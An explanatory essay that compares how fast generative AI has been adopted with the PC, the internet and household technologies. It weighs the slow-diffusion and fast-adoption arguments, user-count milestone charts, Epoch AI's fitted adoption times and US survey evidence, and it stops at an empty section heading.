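# How Fast Generative AI Has Been Adopted, Compared with Earlier Technologies

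## The disagreement about speed, and what adoption means

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to prompts. It reached a mass market in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Many economists class it as a general-purpose technology, a term for inventions such as the steam engine, electricity and the personal computer (PC), which spread into almost every kind of production, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Earlier general-purpose technologies changed the economy greatly, but took decades to do so. Whether generative AI will take as long is disputed. The two sides also disagree about whether it has spread quickly so far, even though they look at much the same figures for the years since 2022.

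The disagreement about speed is partly about what "adoption" means. The word can describe a person who tries a chatbot once, a law firm that buys licences for its staff, or a hospital that rebuilds its admissions around AI. Strictly, adoption is when a person or firm starts using a technology. Diffusion is the longer process in which the technology spreads through an economy and changes how people organise their work. Much of the confusion comes from reading adoption figures as if they measured diffusion.

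### The slow-diffusion claim

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's large economic effects will arrive over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word isn't meant to belittle AI. They divide technical change into stages. Invention is developing new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is turning methods into usable products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption is when an individual, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use increases, and for a disruptive technology it may require changes to the structure of firms, social norms and laws.

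In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan paired the stages with different measures: benchmarks for models, trials of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final adaptation of organisations and institutions. Even a perfectly accurate survey of users can contain no information about that adaptation.

Their main historical case is factory electrification, drawing on the economic historian Paul David's analysis. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were common but had no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified found no large gain in efficiency. The gains came once they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also required new ways of controlling the work, more autonomy for workers, and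 different hiring and training. Firms in many industries had to discover this by experiment.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect diffusion to stay slow where mistakes could do serious harm. They earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic shows why caution can be sensible. It looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a physician who hasn't yet recognized the condition. These examples involve predictive systems, so they apply to generative AI only by analogy.

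Elsewhere the obstacles are more ordinary. Much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads, so developers have to learn what a useful product looks like sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the pair published in September 2025, adds that the parts of a workflow that AI speeds up are rarely the bottleneck, because earlier software has already captured most of the gains available there. The real bottlenecks are often regulation or coordination between organisations. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the consequences of failing to modernise it are plain. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer formalised a related idea, which he called the O-ring model. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies it to AI, arguing that the part that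 is hardest to replace sets the pace of any complicated process, so growth will depend on what AI does not improve.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, and they warned readers against treating a disappointing model as support for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. Testing their claim therefore means looking mainly at AI's use and the effects of that use. Their causal framework alone is hard to refute, and they acknowledge that many readers find it almost tautological, but a few years of data can begin to test their claim that the effects will take decades. They concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

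Other writers have reached similar conclusions from economic history. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here means general-purpose technology), the economist Robin Hanson notes that steam, electricity and PCs brought benefits only after firms had reorganised their processes and built complementary capital. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* puts the lag between the invention of electric motors and the transformation of factory production at about fifty years. It adds that railways at first increased the number of draft horses, which were needed to connect the trains with farms and houses. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* makes the milder argument that AI will spread faster than electricity, which arguably took up to forty years, but that new technologies usually take longer than even sophisticated observers expect.

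### The case that this time is faster

The opposing view is that generative AI is spreading faster than any earlier general-purpose technology, so history is a poor guide. Few people assert both claims equally strongly.

*After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, concluded that AI had spread faster than almost all technologies in history. It compared ChatGPT with household technologies of the twentieth century. Later household technologies tended to spread faster than earlier ones, and ChatGPT spread faster than even an extrapolation of that trend would predict. Epoch AI left open whether the pace would last, and the obstacles it listed (regulation, lack of know-how, scarce computing power and the need to restructure organisations) overlap heavily with Kapoor and Narayanan's.

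Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models and so has an interest in the matter, called the speed of adoption "unprecedented". The reasons it gave were that people can reach AI through devices and networks they already have, and can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. But it also expected AI to follow a pattern similar to that of twentieth-century technologies, on shorter timelines. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise puts adoption of generative AI ahead of that of the PC and the internet at the same age. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that adoption may be much faster than for earlier general-purpose technologies, which would leave workers and businesses less time to adapt, though he called the depth of adoption unclear.

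The stronger claim, that history misleads, rests on a different argument, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Highly capable AI systems might overcome the normal barriers to adoption by adapting to each organisation, clearing their own deployment bottlenecks and learning on the job. Factory owners had to work out for themselves what electric motors were good for, but on this view a capable enough AI system would do much of that work. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that many of the limits are external to the system, so better technical design cannot remove them. This seems to be the central disagreement, and the early record of chatbots provides only indirect evidence about it.

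Experts still disagree about the speed of adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts coding assistants, which software developers widely adopted within one to four years of release, with health care, where systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Even in health care the delay is only a few years, but widespread deployment is a smaller change than the reorganisation Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind.

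### Breadth, intensity, units and windows

An adoption rate is the share of a stated population that uses a technology. Economists call this breadth of use the extensive margin. The intensive margin is how much each user uses the technology, measured in days, hours, money or tokens (the units of text that AI models read and write). A technology can have a high adoption rate even if each user spends little time on it. If 50 of 100 workers each use a chatbot for two hours of a 40-hour week, the adoption rate is 50 percent, but the share of all work hours spent using it is 100 out of 4,000, or 2.5 percent.

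Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists behind a leading series of US surveys, assume that AI's economic impact depends on both how quickly it is adopted and how intensively it is used. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) therefore measure both in *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* plots use in the last week, work hours assisted and time saved as separate lines. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the best-known US adoption figure measures only how widely AI is used.

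The unit matters as much. A survey can count people, workers, households or firms, and a rate for one is no substitute for a rate for another. Epoch AI's historical comparison set individuals who use ChatGPT against households that own an appliance, which, as it acknowledged, is not quite like for like: one telephone in the hall makes a whole family adopters. Among firms there is a further choice. A plain firm rate gives a corner shop and a national bank the same weight. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees:

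employment-weighted rate = (employees of firms that use AI) / (employees of all firms)

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. Weighted by employment, the rate was 32 percent, because large firms were more likely to use AI. Neither figure is the share of employees who use AI, since a firm counts in full even if only one department uses it. Most adopting firms used AI in three or fewer functions.

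Survey results also depend on the look-back window, the period that a question covers. Asking whether people have ever used generative AI counts someone who tried it once as an adopter. Asking about the last month, the last two weeks or the last week excludes progressively more occasional users, and asking about daily use leaves only habitual users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90 percent of generative AI users say they use it every week, but only a quarter say they use it every day. Two accurate surveys of the same population could therefore differ more than threefold if one asked about weekly use and the other about daily use.

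### The S-curve

Adoption rates usually trace an S over time, slow at first, then steep, then flat. The standard formula is the logistic function:

a(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here a(t) is the adoption rate at time t, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the adoption rate at which the curve levels off. t0 is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half of K and grows fastest, and r sets how steep the curve is. The formula follows from assuming that growth equals r × a × (1 - a/K), so it depends on how many people already use the technology and how far adoption is from the ceiling. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, which is 4.4 years if r is 1 and 22 years if r is 0.2.

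Early data give a very poor estimate of the ceiling, K. Long before the midpoint, t0, the curve is almost purely exponential, and the effects of K and t0 can't be separated. In a hypothetical example, two technologies both have r equal to 1, but one has a ceiling of 90 percent and a midpoint at year 5, while the other has a ceiling of 30 percent and a midpoint at year 3.9. After two years their adoption rates are 4.3 and 3.9 percent, a difference few surveys could detect. After seven years the rates are 79 and 29 percent.

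This is why observers can fit the same type of curve to early figures and reach different conclusions. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) interprets low but rising use among US firms as the start of an S-curve and a sign that AI is following an incremental path. Epoch AI fitted a logistic curve to data on business payments and projected that a large majority of US businesses would be paying for AI by 2028, though it called this extrapolation naive. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) found only a limited number of quantitative diffusion models specific to AI, so there is little modelling that could settle the disagreement.

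According to the slow-diffusion claim, trying a chatbot, relying on it at work and reorganising a firm around it follow separate curves, each with its own K, r and t0. We therefore can't infer the midpoint for reorganising firms from a steep curve for trying chatbots.

### What each view predicts

Kapoor and Narayanan did not attach probabilities to their view, and the rival view has no single author, so some of these predictions are inferences from the arguments, not forecasts that anyone made.

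| What to observe | Slow-diffusion claim | Rival view |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Can rise very fast, then slows once the curious have tried it | Rises faster than for the PC or the internet, and the pace persists |
| Intensity of use | Low for most users, and rises slowly as habits and workflows change | Rises steeply along with the number of users |
| Spread into consequential work | Lags far behind casual use, with safety and regulation setting the pace | Follows within years, as systems improve and firms copy successful rivals |
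| Productivity | Large gains only after reorganisation, over decades | A marked acceleration within years |

The number of users is the weakest test of the two views. People had to buy a PC or wait for electricity to reach their building, but anyone with a browser can use a free chatbot on the day it is released. In their guide, Kapoor and Narayanan insist that such deployment "is not diffusion", but they grant that instant access probably made diffusion slightly faster. Instant access also makes adoption feel overwhelming, because people must decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it. Quick uptake is therefore compatible with both views, though slow uptake would have seriously weakened the view that opposes theirs.

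Measures of how intensively people use AI, and whether they use it for consequential work, make clearer distinctions, provided that the data describe the task. The guide cites a survey in which a majority of US doctors used AI, but points out that this included transcribing dictated notes. Such a survey counts a doctor who uses AI only for transcription the same as one who lets it choose the treatment. Software development, where AI agents now carry out long tasks, is the most obvious place to look for faster change.

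The disagreement is ultimately about productivity, and productivity data will be slow to resolve it. Syverson (2026) notes that past general-purpose technologies did accelerate productivity growth, but that nobody can yet be certain whether AI is having an economy-wide effect. Weak productivity figures in the first few years do little to show which view is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that proponents of rapid diffusion can also cite electricity, which was transformative but took decades to show up in the statistics. A large, sustained acceleration in productivity before the early 2030s would be much harder to reconcile with the claim that AI diffuses slowly.

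## User counts and charts of years to reach a milestone

The best-known evidence that generative AI spread quickly is a chart of how long various products took to reach a round number of users, such as 100 million. ChatGPT usually has one of the shortest bars. Whoever makes the chart has to choose the milestone and decide when each product launched and who counts as a user. Some of ChatGPT's lead depends on those choices, but by no means all of it.

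### Where the 100 million figure comes from

These charts usually show ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. The figure comes from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS and spread through Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). The analysts used web-traffic data from Similarweb, not OpenAI's records. They estimated that ChatGPT had about 13 million unique visitors a day in January 2023. According to Gizmodo, they put monthly users at about 57 million in December 2022 and 100 million in January. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives the estimate as 123 million monthly unique visitors.

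Visitor counts only approximate user counts. Someone who opened the site on a laptop and a phone may count as two visitors, and someone who looked at the login page and left may count as one. OpenAI's own figure of 100 million dates from November 2023, almost a year after launch, and it is a weekly count, which is harder to reach than a monthly one. The visitor count and OpenAI's figure could therefore both be right.

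According to UBS, TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years. Bhaimiya's *Fastest-growing consumer app in history* gives four and a half years for Spotify, and ZDNET's *ChatGPT just became the fastest-growing 'app' of all time* gives about five years each for Google and Facebook. Even if UBS had counted twice as many ChatGPT users as there were, ChatGPT would still have had seven months to gain the other 50 million before it fell behind TikTok. Epoch AI found only two plausible exceptions to the record, Meta's text app Threads and Pokémon Go, though the 100 million for Pokémon Go were downloads.

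### What the companies count

OpenAI announces weekly ChatGPT users at irregular intervals, so a series has to be assembled from separate reports. The first two points come from Willison (2024), *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*; the following winter's from Fortune (2025); April 2025's from The Decoder; those for August 2025 and February 2026 from ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*; and the late-2025 figure from OpenAI itself. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports monthly users of its Gemini app at most earnings calls. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) collects the recent figures. The earlier ones come from Alphabet (2025) and from a court exhibit described in 9to5Google's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing*.

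| Date | ChatGPT, millions per week | Gemini app, millions per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 | no figure |
| August to October 2024 | 200 | 90 |
| December 2024 | 300 | no figure |
| February to March 2025 | 400 | 350 |
| April 2025 | 500 | no figure |
| July to August 2025 | 700 | 450 |
| October to November 2025 | 800 | 650 |
| February 2026 | 900 | 750 |
| July 2026 | 1,000 | 950 |
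| September to October 2026 | 1,200 | more than 1,000 |

The newest ChatGPT count, from December 2026, is still "over 1.2 billion" weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. The jump between July and September looks odd because ChatGPT had added only 100 million users in the previous five months. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* notes that OpenAI referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users" in September, so part of the rise may reflect a broader count, although the December report attributes the number to ChatGPT alone. Even OpenAI has found the count hard to forecast. It had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, as Palazzolo and Woo reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*.

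The two columns measure different things. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines an active user as someone who sent at least one message in the past seven days. It excludes under-18s, and the headline totals may follow different rules. Google's monthly total counts anyone who opened the Gemini app or website at least once, according to The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users*. It omits people who use the same models only in Google Search, Gmail or Docs. Google's AI Mode in Search has separately passed a billion monthly users.

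A monthly count can include many people who use a product only occasionally. The court exhibit put Gemini at 350 million monthly users in March 2025 but only 35 million daily users, or 10 percent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Has 350 Million Monthly Users, Reveals Court Hearing* reported Google's estimate that ChatGPT had about 600 million monthly users that month. Epoch AI used a daily figure of 160 million for ChatGPT, which would make its ratio of daily to monthly users about 27 percent. The Decoder pointed out that Google was defending itself in an antitrust case and had a reason to look small, but the tenfold gap between Gemini's monthly and daily figures doesn't depend on that. Gemini's daily users have since tripled in a year, according to The Next Web.

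Meta's figure is the hardest to interpret. The company claimed a billion monthly users for its assistant, Meta AI, in May 2025 and has given no total since, according to The News in Data. The assistant is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so people can come across it without looking for it. Charts also include outdated numbers of the kind found in an article in The Mainstream (2025), which repeated Meta's claim and gave ChatGPT 180.5 million monthly users when OpenAI was reporting 500 million a week.

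Outside estimates use the same method for every product. In May 2026 figures reproduced by The News in Data, the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Anthropic's Claude 245 million. Google's own figure for Gemini that month was 900 million. Adding such totals together would overcount the people who use AI, because many use more than one product.

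The choice of launch date can affect these comparisons as much as the user count does. The News in Data reports that ChatGPT took 44 months to reach a billion weekly users, while TikTok took 49 months, Instagram 92 and Facebook 103 to reach a billion monthly users. Gemini took about 41 months counting from March 2023, when Google launched it as Bard, which is close to the roughly 42 months ChatGPT took to reach a billion monthly users. Gizmodo counts from the release of Gemini's standalone app in November 2024, which gives Gemini 21 months and the record ahead of ChatGPT. Meta AI was faster than both at 20 months, but this reflects how many people already had WhatsApp more than it reflects demand for chatbots.

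### Epoch AI's fitted adoption times

Epoch AI based its comparison with household technologies on a graph by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig, which shows the percentage of US households that had each technology, from electricity to the internet, in each year. Electricity took about four decades to go from zero to 70 percent of households, and the telephone took about six.

For each technology, Epoch AI measured the years to reach 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent of households, then fitted a line for each threshold to see how those times had changed over the century. The fitted time to 70 percent fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Times to the lower thresholds fell less. The line for 10 percent sloped slightly upward, which Epoch AI attributed to the small number of technologies. Most of the historical speedup therefore came after the first households had adopted a technology.

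If the trend lines continued to 2022, when ChatGPT launched, a typical household technology launched that year would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent adoption, 10.5 years for 30 percent, 12 for 50 percent and 13 for 70 percent. ChatGPT reached weekly use by 10 percent of the US population in just under 2 years and by 30 percent about six months later, roughly four times as fast as the trend at both thresholds.

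Epoch AI had no US user count, so it estimated one by multiplying OpenAI's worldwide total by the US share of visits to ChatGPT's website. For daily use in March 2025, the calculation is 160 million × 15.7 percent / 340 million people, or 7.4 percent. If Americans visit more often than other users do, this method overstates the number of American users. With the same 15.7 percent share, the 30 percent figure would require about 650 million weekly users worldwide. In the series above, ChatGPT passed that level between April and August 2025, or 2.4 to 2.7 years after launch. This is consistent with Epoch AI's 2.5 years, though the US share may well have shifted, since OpenAI's fastest relative growth has been in Africa and Asia.

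### How fair the comparison is

Comparing individuals with households probably understates ChatGPT's speed. The average US household has about two and a half people, so if 30 percent of individuals used ChatGPT and were spread randomly across households, about 59 percent of households would contain a user (1 - 0.7^2.5 = 0.59). Users cluster in families, so the real figure would be lower, but very likely still above 30 percent. The household curves also measure possession, so a family with a telephone was counted even if nobody made a call that week, whereas a ChatGPT user has to come back to be counted.

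Worldwide milestones are hard to compare for a different reason, which is that the pool of possible users keeps growing. When Facebook reached 100 million users in 2008, roughly 1.5 billion people were online, so it had 6 or 7 percent of internet users. By the end of 2022 more than 5 billion people were online, and ChatGPT's first 100 million users were about 2 percent of them. ChatGPT reached Facebook's 2008 share, some 350 million people, around the start of 2025, a little over two years after launch. Facebook took nearly five years. Measured by share of internet users, ChatGPT was therefore about twice as fast as Facebook, compared with about thirty times as fast when measured by the time to reach 100 million users.

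The most serious objection is that ChatGPT is free to try, and only about 5 percent of its users were paying in April 2025. People who type a question into a free website may have no plans to keep using it, unlike people who buy a refrigerator and expect it to last for years. Equal percentages on the two curves therefore represent very different commitments, however the dates are adjusted.

ChatGPT also relied on phones and internet connections that people already had, so its speed partly reflects how complete those networks were by 2022. The historical trend toward faster adoption already includes some of this advantage, because radios and televisions ran on wiring installed for electric light. Epoch AI thinks better infrastructure probably explains part of that trend. Nobody counts television's adoption time from the first power station, so it would be odd to include the decades spent building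 the internet in ChatGPT's.

Epoch AI included only technologies that had reached 70 percent of households by 2005, when the data end, which excluded even the internet. It acknowledged the selection bias but thought it made little difference. The cut-off also steepens the fall in adoption times, because a product launched in 1985 had to reach 70 percent within 20 years to be included, while one launched in 1900 had a century. Some of the fall therefore comes from the method. The figure of 17 years for 2000 can only be a point on the fitted line, since no product launched that year had been on sale for 17 years by 2005. Correcting for the cut-off would lengthen the predicted times and make ChatGPT look even faster by comparison. However, every technology in the sample succeeded, so the predictions of 12 and 13 years for the upper thresholds assume that ChatGPT will too, which a fast start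 can't establish.

Epoch AI considered measuring adoption from mid-2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, about two and a half years before ChatGPT. The earlier start date changes the results.

| Milestone | Trend prediction | Clock starts with ChatGPT | Clock starts with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of Americans, weekly | 8 years | just under 2 years | just under 4.5 years |
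| 30 percent of Americans, weekly | 10.5 years | about 2.5 years | about 5 years |
| 100 million users worldwide | none | 2 months | about 2 years 8 months |

If the count starts with GPT-3 instead of ChatGPT's launch, the time to reach the milestone becomes 2 years 8 months, and ChatGPT loses the record among apps because TikTok and Instagram were both faster. Its lead over household technologies shrinks from about fourfold to about twofold. ChatGPT's launch is probably the better starting point, because GPT-3 was mainly a tool for developers, and the curves for household technologies start when households could get them.

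Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT went from 10 to 30 percent in six months, or nine to ten if the US share of visits stayed at 15.7 percent, while the trend implies about two and a half years. This gap doesn't depend on the starting date, and it seems to be the strongest evidence in the whole comparison that ChatGPT spread unusually fast.

Milestone charts show that a very large number of people took up a new kind of software within a few years, faster than they took up nearly any earlier product, but the charts are a poor guide to later growth. Threads, one of the two products that may have reached 100 million users faster than ChatGPT, had 500 million monthly users three years after its launch, according to Meta (2026), while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the same age. Twitter peaked at about 336 million users.

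The charts also show only how many people use a technology, not how much they use it or for what, and companies' totals rarely reveal much about who the users are. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* says reliable data on who uses AI is scarce. Epoch AI now polls Americans directly and studies the ChatGPT histories that 5,000 US survey panelists agreed to share.

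## Surveys that put the same question about computers and generative AI

Unlike a company's user count, which isn't based on a fixed population, a population survey can show what share of adults or workers use generative AI. Surveys also allow a fairer comparison with earlier technologies, provided that someone asked a similar question when the earlier technology was equally new. The US government did this for computers in October 1984, when it added questions about computer use to its Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. Forty years later, for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked Americans almost the same questions about generative AI.

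### The survey and its questions

The data on generative AI come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which has run online since 2020 and covers US adults aged 18 to 64. The survey company Qualtrics recruits respondents from its panel of about 15 million people. The panel isn't a random sample of the population, so Qualtrics targets its invitations to match the country by sex, age, race, education, marital status, number of children, household income and region. It drops anyone who finishes in under half the typical time or who won't promise to give their best answers. Participants earn $1.65 to $2.75 per completed survey, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The main results for 2024 combine an August wave of 5,014 responses with a November wave of 5,329.

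Weights correct the remaining mismatches. People aged 18 to 24 made up 15.0 percent of the CPS sample but only 11.7 percent of RPS respondents, so on age alone each RPS respondent in that group would count as 15.0 / 11.7 = 1.28 people. Correcting for age can create a mismatch in education, so an algorithm called raking adjusts one characteristic after another and repeats until they all match. In the paper's online appendix, Bick, Blandin and Deming list 48 statistics that the weights match to the CPS, including employment rates within demographic groups and the mix of occupations.

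The sample can be checked against characteristics that were not used to select it. Even before weighting, the distribution of weekly earnings was close to that in the CPS, and the shares of workers in each industry had a correlation of 0.89 with the government's figures. Among college graduates, however, the most overrepresented degrees were in computing, mathematics and statistics, which is a concern for a survey about AI.

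In 1984, employed respondents answered the question "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" The RPS question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", leaves out "directly", as the government's own question did from 2001. A second pair of questions covers computers "at home" and generative AI "outside your job". Because generative AI was a new concept, respondents first read a definition, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then said whether they had heard of it before. Those who had not heard of it skipped the rest of the AI questions and were counted as non-users.

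### The results for 2024

In late 2024, 39.6 percent of respondents used generative AI, at work or elsewhere. Most of them had used it in the previous week, with 9.2 percent of all respondents using it every day and 23.1 percent on some days. Among workers, 26.5 percent used it for their job, while 25 percent had used a computer for theirs in 1984. The difference was much larger outside work, where 34 percent used generative AI and 5 percent had used computers.

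Bick and colleagues count years from each technology's mass-market launch. They date the PC from August 1981, when IBM released its first; the internet from April 1995, when it opened to commercial traffic; and generative AI from November 2022. About 40 percent of working-age adults were using generative AI after two years. Computers had reached 20 percent after three years, and the internet had reached 20 percent after two. If use grew steadily between the points on Bick and colleagues' chart, computers passed 40 percent after roughly eleven years and the internet after four and a half.

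The comparison with the internet is less exact than the one with computers. The economists' survey data on internet use begin in 2001, so the earlier figures come from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that estimates access from subscriber numbers and includes people of all ages. The two series agree closely where they overlap, but the 1990s figures are not based on answers to the question people were asked about AI. Neither series separates use at work from other use.

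### Why 40 percent became 45

The 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in the journal *Management Science*, puts overall use in late 2024 at 45 percent, higher than the economists' earlier figure from the same 2024 surveys. The difference comes from the opening question about whether respondents had heard of generative AI.

In August 2025 Bick and colleagues randomly split their respondents into two groups. One group answered the questions in the old order, while the other was asked about use first, and non-users could then give not having heard of generative AI as a reason. In the first group 79.6 percent had heard of it, compared with 88.4 percent in the second. The economists suspect that some people in the first group said no because they guessed it would shorten the survey. Among those who said they had heard of generative AI, about the same share used it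 in both groups, so the estimate of overall use rises roughly in proportion, from 39.6 to 44.0 percent (39.6 × 88.4 / 79.6). The full adjustment, which also accounts for age, education and employment, gives 44.6 percent for August 2024 and 46.3 percent for November.

For use at work, the corrected rates are 33.3 and 31.0 percent, or about 32 percent for the two waves together. That is well above the 25 percent of workers who used computers in 1984, which supports the journal version's claim that generative AI spread "faster than" the PC at work. The February 2025 draft had said "as fast as". An October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* included the correction but kept the older phrase, so the later change to "faster than" did not come from new data. The older phrase was cautious even before the correction, because the uncorrected rate was 26.5 percent after two years,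 while computers took three years to reach 25 percent.

Dropping the opening question also makes the survey more like the 1984 one, which did not first ask people whether they had heard of computers. The correction's weakness is that the economists measured it in 2025 but applied it to answers from 2024. They justify this by noting that the share who said they had heard of generative AI barely changed, from 79.4 percent in August 2024 to 79.6 percent a year later. But real awareness was probably rising. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who had heard of AI chatbots rose from 72 percent in August 2024 to 87 percent in February 2026. If awareness rose while the answers in the RPS stayed flat, more people wrongly said they had not heard of generative AI in 2025 than in 2024, and the correction is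 somewhat too large. The true share of workers using generative AI in late 2024 would then lie between 26.5 and 32 percent, still no lower than the share using computers in 1984.

### August 2026, and the claim of a third of the time

By August 2026, 60.8 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and 40.5 percent of workers used it for their job. These figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, where the same economists publish each new wave of the survey. Each wave includes about 3,500 workers, so the work figure has a margin of error of at least 1.6 percentage points.

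The tracker also includes a claim that generative AI reached about 44 percent adoption at work in a third of the time PCs took. August 2026 was three and three-quarter years after ChatGPT's launch, and three times that is a little over eleven years. That would put PCs at 44 percent in late 1992, between the 1989 and 1993 rounds of the government's questions.

But the figure for August is 40.5 percent, not 44. The 44 percent may come from an earlier wave, or the economists may have calculated it differently. The lower figure weakens the claim a little. If computer use at work rose steadily from 25 percent in October 1984 to 44 percent in late 1992, it passed 40.5 percent around the middle of 1991, nearly ten years after the IBM PC came out. Generative AI would then have spread about 2.6 times as fast, instead of three times.

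### Start dates, price and the word "computer"

All of these ratios depend on which year counts as the PC's launch. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that three popular computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, went on sale in 1977. They preferred 1981 because the IBM PC, released that year, was the first computer to sell more than a million units. They chose their launch dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Counting from 1977, computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers and about fifteen to reach 44 percent, so choosing 1981 makes generative AI's lead look smaller. Anyone who dates the PC from the hobbyist machines should arguably also date generative AI from GPT-3, in 2020. Even then, generative AI reached at least a quarter of workers in a little over four years, compared with seven for computers.

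The comparison also favours the PC because the 1984 question was about computers in general. A clerk who worked at a terminal connected to the company's mainframe could answer yes, even if the terminal was older than the IBM PC. Some of the 25 percent would have used a computer at work even without PCs, so PCs must have spread more slowly than the comparison suggests.

The questions about use outside work differ more. The computer question counted only people with access to a computer at home, while the AI question covers use anywhere outside the job, including on a phone. The 1984 count therefore left out students who used a computer only at school, though students who use ChatGPT only at school are counted now. This difference probably widens the gap between 5 and 34 percent, but it can't account for the gap by itself.

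Price probably explains much more of that gap, since chatbots can be free and home computers were expensive. Price matters for the figures on work too, because similar adoption rates don't imply similar benefits when one technology costs so much less to adopt. Bick and colleagues concede this, but add that the low price may also help generative AI spread faster.

### Whether an online panel overstates use

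People who answer online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education, and weighting can't correct for that. In December 2024, the economists repeated their questions in the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, another online survey with a different panel. Overall use was 40.7 percent, close to the RPS's original 39.6 percent. This is only a partial check, because the second survey used the same questions and could have had the same bias towards people who are comfortable online.

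Pew provides a better test because it recruits its panel by mailing a random sample of US addresses and includes people without internet access. In February 2024, 27 percent of adults under 65 told Pew they had used ChatGPT. The share in the RPS was 29 percent, but that was six to nine months later, and use was growing quickly. Among all adults, Pew's figure rose from 23 percent in early 2024 to 34 percent a year later. Its figure for adults under 65 would probably have been near 35 percent by autumn 2024. The RPS figure therefore looks low if anything, even after the correction raised it to 32 percent. This may be partly because Pew counted everyone who had ever used ChatGPT, including those who had stopped.

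The 2026 figures are also closer than they seem. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of all adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, twelve points below the RPS's August figure. However, Pew included people aged 65 and over, only 23 percent of whom used chatbots. The rates for younger groups were 66 percent at ages 18 to 29, 61 percent at 30 to 49 and 42 percent at 50 to 64. Weighting these rates by each group's approximate share of the population gives about 56 percent for everyone aged 18 to 64. The remaining five-point gap could easily reflect six months of growth and the RPS's broader definition, which includes image generators. In addition, 38 percent of workers told Pew they used chatbots for tasks at work, close to the RPS's 40.5 percent.

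Two polls by Epoch AI give more reason for concern. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) reports an online survey from late 2025 in which 3,382 of 5,660 respondents, or 60 percent, had used an AI service in the past week. Three months later the figure was 50 percent, according to *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) by the polling company Ipsos. The second poll used a panel that Ipsos recruits by address, according to Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*. The 60 percent is unweighted, so the true difference may be smaller, but a fall of ten points in three months is hard to believe.

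Recruiting by address doesn't fully solve the problem either. Only 12 percent of the people Pew approached answered its recruitment survey, and after later refusals and dropouts, the cumulative response rate for the 2026 survey was 3 percent. The RPS's agreement with Pew makes a large bias in its estimates unlikely, but an error of a few points is quite possible.

### How wording and look-back windows change the answer

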